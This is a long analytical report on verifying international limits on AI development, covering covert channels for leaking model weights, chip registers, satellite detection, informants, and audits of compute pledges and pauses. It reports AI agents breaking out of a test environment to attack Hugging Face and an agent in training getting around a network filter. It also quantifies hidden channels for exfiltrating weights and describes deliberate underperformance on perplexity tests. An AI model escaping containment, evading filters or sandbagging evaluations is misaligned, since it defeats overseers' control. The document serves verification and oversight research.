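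That calculation is encouraging, but each proof would take much more computation for a frontier model. Cankaya assumes ten times as much for a model a hundred times larger, extrapolating from a trend measured on small models. The proofs also use whole-number arithmetic, which doesn't match an AI chip's, and nobody has yet reproduced a chip's exact rounding inside a proof. Most existing systems also reveal the model's architecture, such as its number of layers, which a developer may want to keep secret.

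The verifier worries that messages could leave the data centre hidden in ordinary replies. If replies are checked by re-running the model, and the check has to tolerate small differences, the developer has some freedom in which words its model sends. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this freedom at 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to carry out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They call this a worst case because it assumes full use of the chips and complete control over every reply.

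The remedy is to make re-runs match exactly, so that inspectors don't have to tolerate any difference. This may slow computation by less than the 67% reported for Verde, which was designed to give identical results on different types of chip. Inspectors don't need that capability if they use the same type of chip as the developer or imitate that chip's rounding in software. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek has released software that makes a large commercial model's results repeatable with supposedly little loss of speed. If other developers can do the same, the largest known hidden channel would nearly close.

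Monitoring the data centre would still leave some smaller covert channels. A developer could fake hardware failures as signals, but at normal failure rates this would carry only about a kilobit a day. Nobody has a good way to limit messages hidden in incoming traffic, because customers can write whatever they like.

### What engineers had built by summer 2026

Much of the equipment is already on sale. Cankaya notes that the Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 devices to tap and timestamp its network traffic, and optical splitters are a standard product. Researchers at Rice University have programmed a network switch to remove hidden messages from packet headers and timing. Cankaya has written software that reproduces the rounding of a model with four billion weights, though it is not yet efficient.

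The gateway existed only as a simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second, whereas a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100,000. Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably require the header-cleaning device to be built in fixed circuits, but nobody had built one that way, and the auditing room was still a design. It was also unclear how to install the taps and power them securely. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reported no known prototype that met any of its three thresholds, but a later addition said that some of the measures would probably reach the prototype stage within months.

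The field is small but growing. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) records that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them.

Cankaya and colleagues think a first demonstration of the gateway would need only one server answering questions, one gateway and one server for checking, and that a small team could develop the gateway in a few months. This pilot could show whether the hashes and re-runs agree at realistic speeds. It would provide much less evidence about whether guards and sensors can keep every other signal inside a building with 100,000 chips. To test that, the parties would have to let skilled attackers try to get past the monitoring at a full-sized site.

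## Finding data centres and chips that were never declared

Taps and re-runs cover only buildings the verifier knows about. A developer could pass every check at its declared data centre and train the forbidden model somewhere else.

The second site need not be enormous, because 10,000 chips can complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in nearly four months at the speed assumed earlier. *Google Omaha*, a profile of a Nebraska data centre by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, puts that data centre at 237 megawatts for computing power equal to 199,000 H100s, or about 1.2 kilowatts each. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need about 12 megawatts. Cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50%, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*, for a total of 14 to 18 megawatts. A run ten times larger, finished in the same time, would need 140 to 180 megawatts.

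### The traces a site leaves

An undeclared data centre still needs chips, a new or converted building, power, cooling and staff. Wasil and colleagues list five ways for a government to look for signs of one without the suspected party's permission. Remote sensing can pick up cooling equipment in satellite photographs and heat with infrared sensors. Electricity data, obtained by espionage if necessary, may show a large load that no declared user accounts for. Customs records may show more chips entering a region than its declared sites could hold. Banks can flag large purchases of AI hardware, and insiders can report undeclared sites.

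A determined state has ways to hide each of these traces. It can build underground and pump the heat into a large body of water, or put the data centre inside a power plant. It can buy through shell companies, make its own chips, and keep the staff small. But hiding one trace often creates another. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data centre. Satellites would miss it, but only a few companies have the experience to build one, and their employees would know about it.

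Inspectors can learn much more if the suspect lets them in. At a chip factory, they could count the lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and measure the floor area to get an upper limit on production. At a known data centre, they could check the building during construction, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, to make sure it has no hidden rooms for an extra cluster. Wasil and colleagues also describe methods that require changes to the chips themselves, such as location tracking.

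### A chip balance

A verifier can also look for missing chips before looking for a building. The calculation resembles nuclear material accounting:

chips unaccounted for = chips made and sold − chips located − chips retired

*Largest AI Data Center*, an analysis of Epoch's data, estimates that the world had the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s on 31 March 2026, of which the data covered 5.2 million. The other 15 million were mostly in ordinary places that nobody had catalogued, so comparing chips sold with chips located in public data would be useless for finding a cheat. Under an agreement, owners would have to declare their chips. Suppose inspectors then confirm 19.6 million and owners prove that they have scrapped 400,000, leaving 200,000 unaccounted for. If the sales figures are uncertain by 1%, or 202,000 chips, the gap could be an error in those figures or a very large hidden cluster.

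The table shows how long a forbidden run would take on a cluster the size of the error. The times are calculated with every chip working at full speed, so real runs would take perhaps two or three times as long.

| Chips in the balance | Error | Chips it could hide | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 10,000 | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| 1 million | 5% | 50,000 | 23 days | 231 days |
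| 20.2 million | 1% | 202,000 | 6 days | 57 days |
| 20.2 million | 5% | 1,010,000 | 28 hours | 11 days |

If the verifier also wants few false alarms, the smallest loss it can reliably detect is larger. Under the same test that gave 263 kg of plutonium for Rokkasho, a 1% standard error in the estimate of the world's chip stock would put that loss at about 665,000 chips. A cluster of that size could finish the smaller run in 42 hours.

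Even a 1% margin of error would be a big improvement on public estimates. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. That range spans half a million chips, enough to complete 10²⁶ operations in a little over two days.

Because chips carry serial numbers, a verifier with complete sales lists from the manufacturers could identify which chips are missing and ask each buyer where they went. Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and owner of a random sample of chips from the factory to destruction. Inspectors would need to check about 6,000 of 20.2 million chips to have a 95% chance of picking at least one from a hidden cluster of 10,000. Some honest owners will have lost chips too, so one missing chip proves very little. Owners could also report working chips as broken, so the verifier should ask to see the broken chips.

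The register would have gaps from the start, because some chips changed hands long before anyone thought of recording them. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a Financial Times report that High-Flyer, a Chinese trading firm, had acquired more than 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips by mid-2022. The register would also miss chips from a second supply chain if the state that controls it won't open its factories. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. But 4% of the H100s in the 2024 estimate would still be 60,000 to 80,000 chips, several times what the smaller run needs.

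### What smuggling cases show

US export controls offer a partial test of finding undeclared chips, because they forbid selling advanced AI chips to China without a licence and so give smugglers a reason to hide shipments. In August 2025 the US Justice Department charged two people who ran ALX Solutions, a Californian company. Prosecutors alleged that the company had sent at least 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but that the payments came from firms in Hong Kong and mainland China. A customs officer who checked only the declared destination would have had little reason to object. Investigators found the mismatch by comparing export records with bank records.

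In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The department cited false shipping papers and more than $50 million in payments from China. In a related case, prosecutors alleged that workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a company that apparently didn't exist. At around $30,000 a chip, $160 million buys roughly 5,000 chips, which could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in seven or eight months. A single smuggling network could therefore supply enough chips to reach a compute ceiling set at that level.

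These cases support Wasil and colleagues' suggestion of combining customs and financial records, but a detection rate can't be calculated from them because nobody knows how many shipments went undetected. American investigators could also search offices and seize phones on their own territory, which they couldn't do to a foreign government buying chips from its own factories.

Smugglers may also prepare for inspections. The Cipher Brief cites a December 2025 report by The Information that the Chinese company DeepSeek was training its next model on thousands of banned Nvidia Blackwell chips, which buyers had obtained through "phantom" data centres in Southeast Asia. No court has tested this allegation. If such a scheme worked, inspectors who visited after delivery would have to return unannounced to check whether chips with the same serial numbers were still there.

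### Measuring a site from above

Analysts already measure known AI data centres from the outside. Epoch combines satellite images with building permits and company statements, and its most useful clue is the cooling equipment on or beside the building. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the number and size of the fans and chillers indicate how much power the site can handle. Epoch then estimates computing capacity from that power and the likely type of chip.

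These power estimates are rough. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that Epoch's estimates for Colossus, the xAI data centre in Memphis, ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published figure was 300. Analysts can count cooling towers but can't see how fast the fans are turning, and some designs show no clear cooling equipment. Electrical equipment offers a separate check. A substation at Colossus looked about the same size as one that the local utility had rated at 150 megawatts, and the utility later confirmed that another 150 megawatts was planned. TechSpot reported that Epoch also used land-use maps, gas-turbine permits and aerial images to estimate that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio drew roughly 691 megawatts.

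Pictures are especially good for checking what a company has announced. In April 2025 Khazna, a data-centre builder in the United Arab Emirates, said the steel structures at its Ajman site were complete. Images from that month showed that parts of the foundations were still missing, and the steel seems to have neared completion only around August, though Khazna may have meant something else by the term. In Memphis, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints the company began removing the extra ones, and an October satellite image showed 12.

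The same approach works in countries that publish less. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* summarises a November 2026 report that put the computing capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 7% of that of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre. Epoch is much less certain about how much compute it is missing than about the sites it has found. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its database held 46% of global AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

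### Searching without an address

Epoch found the sites in its database mostly through company announcements, news reports, social media and other people's lists. It also found one unknown site by chance while looking at images of a known site nearby. Public sources work because most builders want investors, customers and permits, and have no wish to hide. A builder trying to hide a site would leave Epoch far fewer leads.

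Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that large data centres can be found because their huge chillers are hard to hide. The Federation of American Scientists is more doubtful, because it thinks even very large data centres may look too generic to find without a lead. Both can be right, because chillers are easy to see once an analyst is looking at the correct roof, but factories, warehouses and hospitals have cooling equipment too.

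Suppose a country has 100,000 large industrial buildings, one of which is a secret data centre. Software that wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would leave analysts with about 1,000 buildings to rule out. This problem doesn't arise when measuring a known site. The Federation also describes automatic detection as mostly conceptual. For a government, buying the images would be easier than searching them. At $15 per square kilometre, the bottom of the commercial price range, one pass over a country the size of China would cost about $144 million.

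Small sites are even harder to find. The Federation's method is meant for data centres of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and the 10,000-chip cluster would use less than 20. It could fit in an existing building, leaving no construction for satellites to photograph. Infrared images might help. The company SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that can distinguish heat sources 3.5 metres across, but many legal businesses also give off heat.

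A verifier would therefore want a lead from chip records or an informant before turning to satellite images. Baker and colleagues treat the images as a supplement for much the same reason. The verifier would also have many legitimate sites to sort through. According to George Washington University, *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), a study by the intelligence company Strider and the American non-profit SCSP, counted more than 250 AI data centres that China had built or announced by mid-2024.

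### Asking a chip where it is

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to confirm that declared chips have not been moved. Inspectors could immediately start visiting sites, counting the chips and installing cameras. The chips can also transmit proof of their location.

A remote check of a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away by cable. The owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther from the server than it is, but can't make it seem closer.

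A server in Singapore can help check whether a chip is there, as its owner has declared, by timing the chip's replies. A round trip to Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre. If the chip replies within 5 milliseconds, it can't be in Shenzhen, though it could be across the border in Malaysia. If it takes 40, it may be in Shenzhen or in Singapore on a slow connection. Radio travels faster than light in fibre, so a cautious verifier would allow for a shorter minimum time. It would also place several servers near the declared site.

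The test locates a chip's key rather than the chip itself, so if someone extracts the key, an ordinary computer in Singapore can respond on behalf of a chip in another country. The test also can't locate a chip that doesn't respond. A smuggled chip presumably wouldn't respond, but neither would a legitimate one that was broken or switched off. If 2% of the world's chips failed to respond for innocent reasons, the verifier would have about 400,000 to investigate.

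Baker and colleagues describe how a chip could slow itself down unless it regularly received a digitally signed licence, so a hidden cluster would soon become useless. Tampering and older chips would be obstacles, as they are for other monitoring inside the chip.

In May 2025, US senators introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced chips sold abroad. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built software that customers could choose to install, which locates chips using signal delay and other data. Because installation is voluntary, smugglers can leave the software out, though it may help honest companies keep track of their machines.

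### Rented chips and scattered sites

A developer can rent chips instead of smuggling them. Lawfare reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are investing billions of dollars in data centres across Southeast Asia, and Futurism's *Manchurian Moves* describes Chinese companies renting capacity in Malaysia. Every chip may be registered under its true owner, so the count shows no missing chips even though the forbidden run goes ahead under a customer name the verifier doesn't recognise.

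There is a lot of computing capacity to rent. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) points out that the leading developers do not use most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A verifier could get most of the customer records from those five, but the other 29% of a 20-million-chip stock is nearly 6 million chips. Baker and colleagues propose requiring cloud providers and host governments to report suspicious use. A report would put the customer under suspicion, and a provider that failed to report a run it must have noticed would become a suspect too. This works only if every country with many chips takes part.

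Splitting a training run among small sites would defeat most searches for buildings. Twenty sites with 500 chips each would draw under a megawatt per site. MIRI warns that advances in this kind of training will make indirect detection methods less reliable. For now, splitting a run makes it much slower. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) says that the largest successful decentralised run reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and even that run used proper AI chips. It also cites an estimate that training a leading model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers.

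Those comparisons are more reassuring about phones than about twenty server rooms with fast connections between them. Tracking chips would still help, because the developer needs 10,000 chips wherever it puts them.

### People who know

An informant can reveal a site that cameras would miss, and large AI projects involve many potential informants. Baker and colleagues counted the people credited with several well-known models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These counts leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. Stargate in Abilene, Texas, one of the largest sites, needs a few thousand construction workers for about two years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

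Suppose that each person who knows about a forbidden run has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 287 people, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 76%. With 20, it is under 10%. A government would choose the 20 for their loyalty and watch them closely, so the true figure would be even lower. Using AI systems as engineers could also reduce the number of people who know. Baker and colleagues mention that such systems could be required to report violations, but the people running a secret project could remove that behaviour.

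Money can encourage informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who exposed the misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million from a $415 million settlement. An employee in a secret state laboratory has less protection, because the government that would normally protect a whistleblower is the one breaking the agreement. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular face-to-face interviews with staff, so that an employer can't cut off contact without the verifier noticing. Someone working at an undeclared site won't be on the interview list, but a colleague at a declared site may notice his unexplained departure.

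Intelligence agencies don't need the suspect's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies, as with the satellite photographs of North Korea's waste stores. But an agency may be unwilling to reveal its source, which makes its accusation harder for others to check.

### Whether a chip register is too intrusive

Critics of Plan A, a proposed AI agreement between the United States and China, have called its chip rules Orwellian. The plan would require chip factories, large buyers and data centres to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. Astral Codex Ten answers that the United States already regulates makers and sellers of controlled medicines such as Xanax in much the same way. Those rules create paperwork and occasional shortages, but they haven't put the rest of the population under surveillance.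 AI chips should be easier to regulate because there are fewer factories, and an H100 costs about $40,000, so hardly anyone has one at home. If production of consumer devices doubled, Plan A might include a tax on them or changes to their chips, but it still wouldn't require a licence to own a laptop.

The comparison is convincing for a register, but less so for another part of Plan A, under which data-centre chips would eventually carry software that lets either government halt their work. Pharmacy regulators cannot cut off another country's medicine. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile government could abuse the power to halt chips, and describe a milder version in which the prover issues its own licences and the verifier can see them but cannot refuse them.

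## Promises to pause training or cap research compute

A verifier may know where every chip is and still be unable to tell whether its owner kept a promise about how to use it. OpenAI made such a promise on 5 July 2023, when it committed a fifth of its compute to working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that was to solve the problem within four years.

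### OpenAI's 20% pledge

Less than a year later, Sutskever and Leike had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had never kept the promise. They said the company's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, even though the team's total never came close to 20%. Quartz reported that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2% of compute, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

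The sources were anonymous, but their accounts are consistent and specific. Even if everything they said is true, it would still be hard to establish a breach because of how OpenAI worded the promise in *Introducing Superalignment*: "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

One of Fortune's sources said that OpenAI never made clear whether this meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. If the company had secured the equivalent of 100,000 chips by July 2023, the team could expect 20,000 chips a year on the first reading and 5,000 on the second. In May 2024, OpenAI could also have claimed that it planned to provide most of the compute near the end of the four years, which run until July 2027.

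The words "to date" tie the promised amount to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, so it becomes a smaller share of the total as the company buys more chips. If its fleet had tripled to 300,000, the 5,000 chips would be 1.7% of the total. A share of 1 to 2% might then be consistent with one reading of the promise, even though it looks like clear evidence of a breach. It's also unclear whether "secured" includes chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received. And since the company expected many teams to contribute, it could count alignment work done elsewhere.

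Fortune's reporting is strong evidence that the team did not get the compute it expected. To establish a breach, the parties would have needed a starting total, a yearly schedule, and a rule about whose work counted.

### A threshold without a public number

Two years later, Microsoft and OpenAI put a compute threshold into a commercial agreement. Microsoft (2025) announced on 28 October that it could pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks, without OpenAI. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be "subject to compute thresholds" significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models. OpenAI published the same wording, and neither company gave a figure for the thresholds.

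TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes the threshold as a limit that Microsoft must not exceed. That is the natural reading, but "subject to" could also mean that crossing the threshold triggers some further duty. The comparison with the "size of systems" is also ambiguous, because a computer twice as large running for half as long does the same number of operations.

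Later changes make it doubtful that the threshold still applies. Microsoft and OpenAI said in a later joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for declaring it had not changed, but by April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison had described the AGI clause as dead. A threshold that applies until AGI is declared makes little sense without a way to declare it, though the companies may have kept it as a fixed limit. They presumably know the number and could detect a breach between themselves, but an outsider could not.

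### The pauses of August and September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning and work on its next model, Astra, and slowed other development. A Fortune headline of 18 August described a two-week pause in AI training. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, says OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks because of Astra's skill at hacking.

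These accounts can all be true, but a verifier would have to look for different things in each. OpenAI's description was narrower than the Fortune headline. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning intended for deployment, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. It could still continue other training. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

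OpenAI announced a much broader pause in late September, after an agent in a training run got around a network filter. It stopped the affected run and said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It said it would resume training once it was confident it had added enough safeguards. Outsiders cannot tell from that condition when the pause should end, so it would be hard to call an early restart a breach.

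All the accounts of these pauses come from the companies themselves. An outsider could confirm a complete shutdown from a site's power use, but a company that pauses only one kind of training can use the chips for other work and draw about as much power as before. Evaluators embedded in the company, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed in September, might be able to check whether particular runs had stopped.

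A company that pauses alone also has a strong reason to end the pause early. Rodriguez notes that each week of delay lets rivals release better models and attract customers, investors and researchers. Competing companies could pause together, though competition law makes that risky. Public support for slowing down doesn't commit a company to anything. Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing that Amodei's call to slow down "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

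### Recording what every chip did

Lifland argues that almost any promise to slow AI development, short of switching the chips off, requires the kind of compute reports he proposes. Auditors would check whether the compute they can see follows the declared split, and whether the company is using any compute they can't see. Both checks matter even if the promise doesn't mention compute. If a company agrees not to use a new model internally for three months, auditors can verify this only if they know that none of its machines, declared or hidden, is running the model. The same applies to a pause, because a company could continue the work on chips that nobody monitors.

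Larsen and Dean have worked out how the company could make such reports. It would log the chip type, hours used and time of every workload. For a research job, the log would also identify the person responsible, the code and the data. It would link to any jobs or AI agents the job started and to any agent that launched it. Auditors could then trace a chain of automated experiments back to its source.

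Work for customers needs a different record, including the account, the model, the number of tokens, and whether the results feed into training. Auditors could usually read the text too, but under some customers' contracts the provider keeps none of it. For those customers, the log would show how much text the model processed but not what it was about. A company could exploit this by doing its own research through an account that looks like a customer's.

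The company would then convert all the hours into one unit and divide the workloads into capabilities research and everything else, using AI classifiers and human reviewers. Larsen and Dean define capabilities compute as compute used for any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This work includes testing algorithms, producing training data, training models, and any internal use of models that helps with these. Chips that are switched off, broken or kept as spares go into a separate idle category.

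Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals, its conversion ratios, its method, an estimate of the error, and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish through a channel where false statements carry penalties. They suggest starting with the safety framework required by SB 53, a California law, and moving to financial disclosures or something equally strict. The threat of liability might also make a chief executive check the figures more carefully before signing them.

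Fortnightly totals would have given outsiders some evidence about OpenAI's August pause, but how much would depend on when the pause began. If the paused work normally took 30% of the compute, a two-week pause that matched the reporting period would reduce that work's share to zero. A pause that began halfway through a period would reduce the share to 15% in two consecutive reports, which could also happen in an ordinary slow month. Auditors with access to the log could tell the difference because each entry has a date.

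### What a company has to disclose already

Anthropic's IPO filing shows how far ordinary accounts fall short of this. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion (27%) to serve paying customers. It estimates that free access took at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion (66%) for training, research and internal use.

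That 66% can't be compared directly with a cap on capabilities research, because it also includes safety research and internal work such as office tasks, and because it is a share of spending rather than computation. A dollar may buy more computation on one type of chip than on another, and Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD without giving the proportions.

### Putting unlike chips into one unit

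Larsen and Dean suggest measuring compute in H100-equivalents, so a chip that does three times the work of an H100 would count as three. The physics grid compares its processors using a benchmark score, but a single score can hide differences between AI chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists operations per second, memory and the connections between devices as ways to measure compute. A new chip might have four times the speed of an old one but only twice the memory. The number of old chips it should count as would then depend on whether the work needed speed or memory.

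The choice of ratio affects whether a company is within its cap. Suppose a small company has about 1,200 H100s and 600 newer chips, and the parties count each newer chip as three H100s. In one fortnight its ledger looks like this:

| Workload | H100 hours | Newer-chip hours | H100-equivalent hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 250,000 | 60,000 | 430,000 | 43% |
| Safeguard classifiers (monitors for misuse) | 30,000 | 0 | 30,000 | 3% |
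| Capabilities research | 20,000 | 60,000 | 200,000 | 20% |
| Other research | 60,000 | 60,000 | 240,000 | 24% |
| Idle | 40,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 10% |
| Total | 400,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 100% |

The company is exactly at a 20% cap. If the parties counted each newer chip as two H100s, capabilities research would use 140,000 of 800,000 hours, or 17.5%. At a ratio of four, it would use 260,000 of 1.2 million, or 21.7%, and the company would be in breach without doing anything differently. A company that does its research mostly on new chips therefore benefits from a low ratio. The parties should agree on the ratios before anyone knows which ones would favor them.

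### How a wrong label moves the cap

Now suppose that one project in "other research" used 60,000 H100-equivalent hours to test coding agents. The company called it an evaluation but trained its next model on the agents' best solutions. The project should count as capabilities research, which rises to 260,000 hours, or 26% of the total. That is 6 percentage points over the cap, or 30% more capabilities research than the company was allowed. Checking the ledger's chip-hours and re-running the workload would not have revealed the breach, because the hours were real and the workload would have given the declared result.

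Mistakes can also make an honest company look guilty. If reviewers decided that a 40,000-hour safety study had made the model reason slightly better, the company would reach 24% under the broad definition. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn that ambiguous accounting rules create loopholes, but they also want rules that don't discourage companies from reducing risk. Those aims can conflict here, because a definition broad enough to prevent relabelling also counts some safety research against the cap.

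The 30 published project descriptions would help to find wrong labels. If the sample comes from the 240,000 hours of other research, it will almost certainly include the mislabelled project, which makes up a quarter of those hours. It would have a 72% chance of including a project of 10,000 hours. But reviewers must also recognise from the description that the label is wrong. If they would recognise only one wrong label in five, the chance of catching the large project falls to about 20%, and the small one to about 14%. Repeating the sample every fortnight might not help much, because a description that misleads reviewers once will probably mislead them again.

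Inspectors could also rank jobs by compute and audit the largest for capabilities research, as AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests. This would find the 60,000-hour project quickly, but a company could split it into many small jobs. The links between jobs in the log would help inspectors detect the split, as long as the company records those links honestly.

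*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that would avoid most arguments about how work is labelled. For example, a company would have to spend at least 70% of its compute on serving customers and another 25% on safety work whose code and results it must publish, with limited exceptions. Anything it wanted to keep secret would have to fit in the remaining 5%. Auditors would check that the safety work was public and wouldn't need to decide whether it was really about safety. A company could still include capabilities research in the 25%, but it would gain much less by doing so because its rivals could read the results.

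### The claim of a 6% error

Larsen and Dean don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to get around it. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even against a company trying hard to cheat. That figure is an estimate for a proposed system, and no audit has yet measured such an error rate.

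The size of the buffer the parties need depends on what the 6% is a percentage of. If the error can be as large as 6% of all the company's compute, a reported 20% could be a true 26%, the same excess as in the ledger. To guarantee a true share below 20%, the parties would have to set the reported limit at 14%. If the error is 6% of the capabilities figure itself, the true share would be at most 21.2%, and a much smaller buffer would be enough.

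Even with the larger error, most of a big reduction in research compute would remain. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company that isn't slowing down uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research, and one that is slowing down uses 20%. If the second company actually used 26%, it would still have cut its research compute by about three fifths. A 6-point error is therefore tolerable if the goal is to slow an industry down, but too large for deciding whether a company at 21% has broken its promise.

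Any overall figure also has to combine different kinds of error. Sampling can estimate how much logged work is mislabeled, but not how much work is missing from the log, including research the company did by paying to use another developer's models. Larsen and Dean single out the use of outside compute and misclassification as abuses that could happen without anyone explicitly lying, as staff look for ways to keep the reported number down. They propose that companies state in each report that they have done neither.

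### Perplexity as a measure of results

Instead of counting the compute that goes into research, the parties could measure how good the resulting models are. The common limits that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November 2026 rest partly on such a measure. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he published the company's internal scores, which are logarithms of perplexity. To calculate one, a tester gives the model a text of N tokens and notes the probability p that it assigned to each token before seeing it. The score is the average of the negative logarithms:

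L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower score means better predictions. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%. GPT-4 scored 0.91, which corresponds to about 40%. Pachocki writes that a model at about 0.76, or 47%, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, or around 50%, but does not claim to know what they will be.

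A perplexity limit avoids the problem of classifying research. It also captures gains from better algorithms, which a compute limit misses. An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made this point in a personal capacity in a comment that thezvi quotes.

However, the measure has a large gap because it describes the base model, before the developer trains it to reason through problems or use tools. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly improves what a model can do without reducing its perplexity. According to thezvi, OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Under a perplexity limit, the company would have seemed to make little progress while it developed reasoning models.

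Companies can compare their models' scores if they use the same text and divide it into the same tokens. Microsoft's AI division made such a comparison with OpenAI's permission. It reported a score of 0.819 for its model MAI-2 Base, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For companies that use different tokens, Microsoft suggested bits per byte, which divides the total error by the length of the text in bytes. The two models in the earlier example, which had equal total errors but divided the text into 130 and 160 tokens, would then get the same score.

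The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The snapshot is a poor basis for a common limit because OpenAI's models may be better prepared for it than other developers' models. According to thezvi, OpenAI admits the sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape comes partly from how OpenAI measured it. An agreement would need a larger text from a neutral source.

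A limit would also give a developer near it a reason to want its model to do badly on the test. The developer could submit an earlier checkpoint, or train the model slightly to make it worse at predicting the test text. The verifier would therefore need to know that the tested weights were the best the developer had, which again requires a reliable record of its training runs.

No other developer had agreed to Pachocki's limits when The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* reported on them. Microsoft then supported publishing the scores, which is a much smaller commitment than stopping training at a given score.

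### For and against capping inputs

The strongest practical reason to cap compute rather than model results is that a verifier can measure compute before a dangerous model exists. A perplexity score requires a trained model, and by then the company has the model the limit was meant to prevent. Compute is also concentrated in a few companies, as the United Nations points out, so a verifier has fewer records to check. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI development, doubts that anyone can measure the frontier at all, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. If he is right, limits on model results have no firm basis.

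Lifland prefers a cap on research compute to a ban on large training runs because a cap slows the development of new methods. Under a ban, researchers could keep improving their methods, building up what he calls a software overhang. When the ban ended, the company could apply all the improvements at once and produce a sudden jump in capability. Rivals could also steal the unused methods while the ban was in force.

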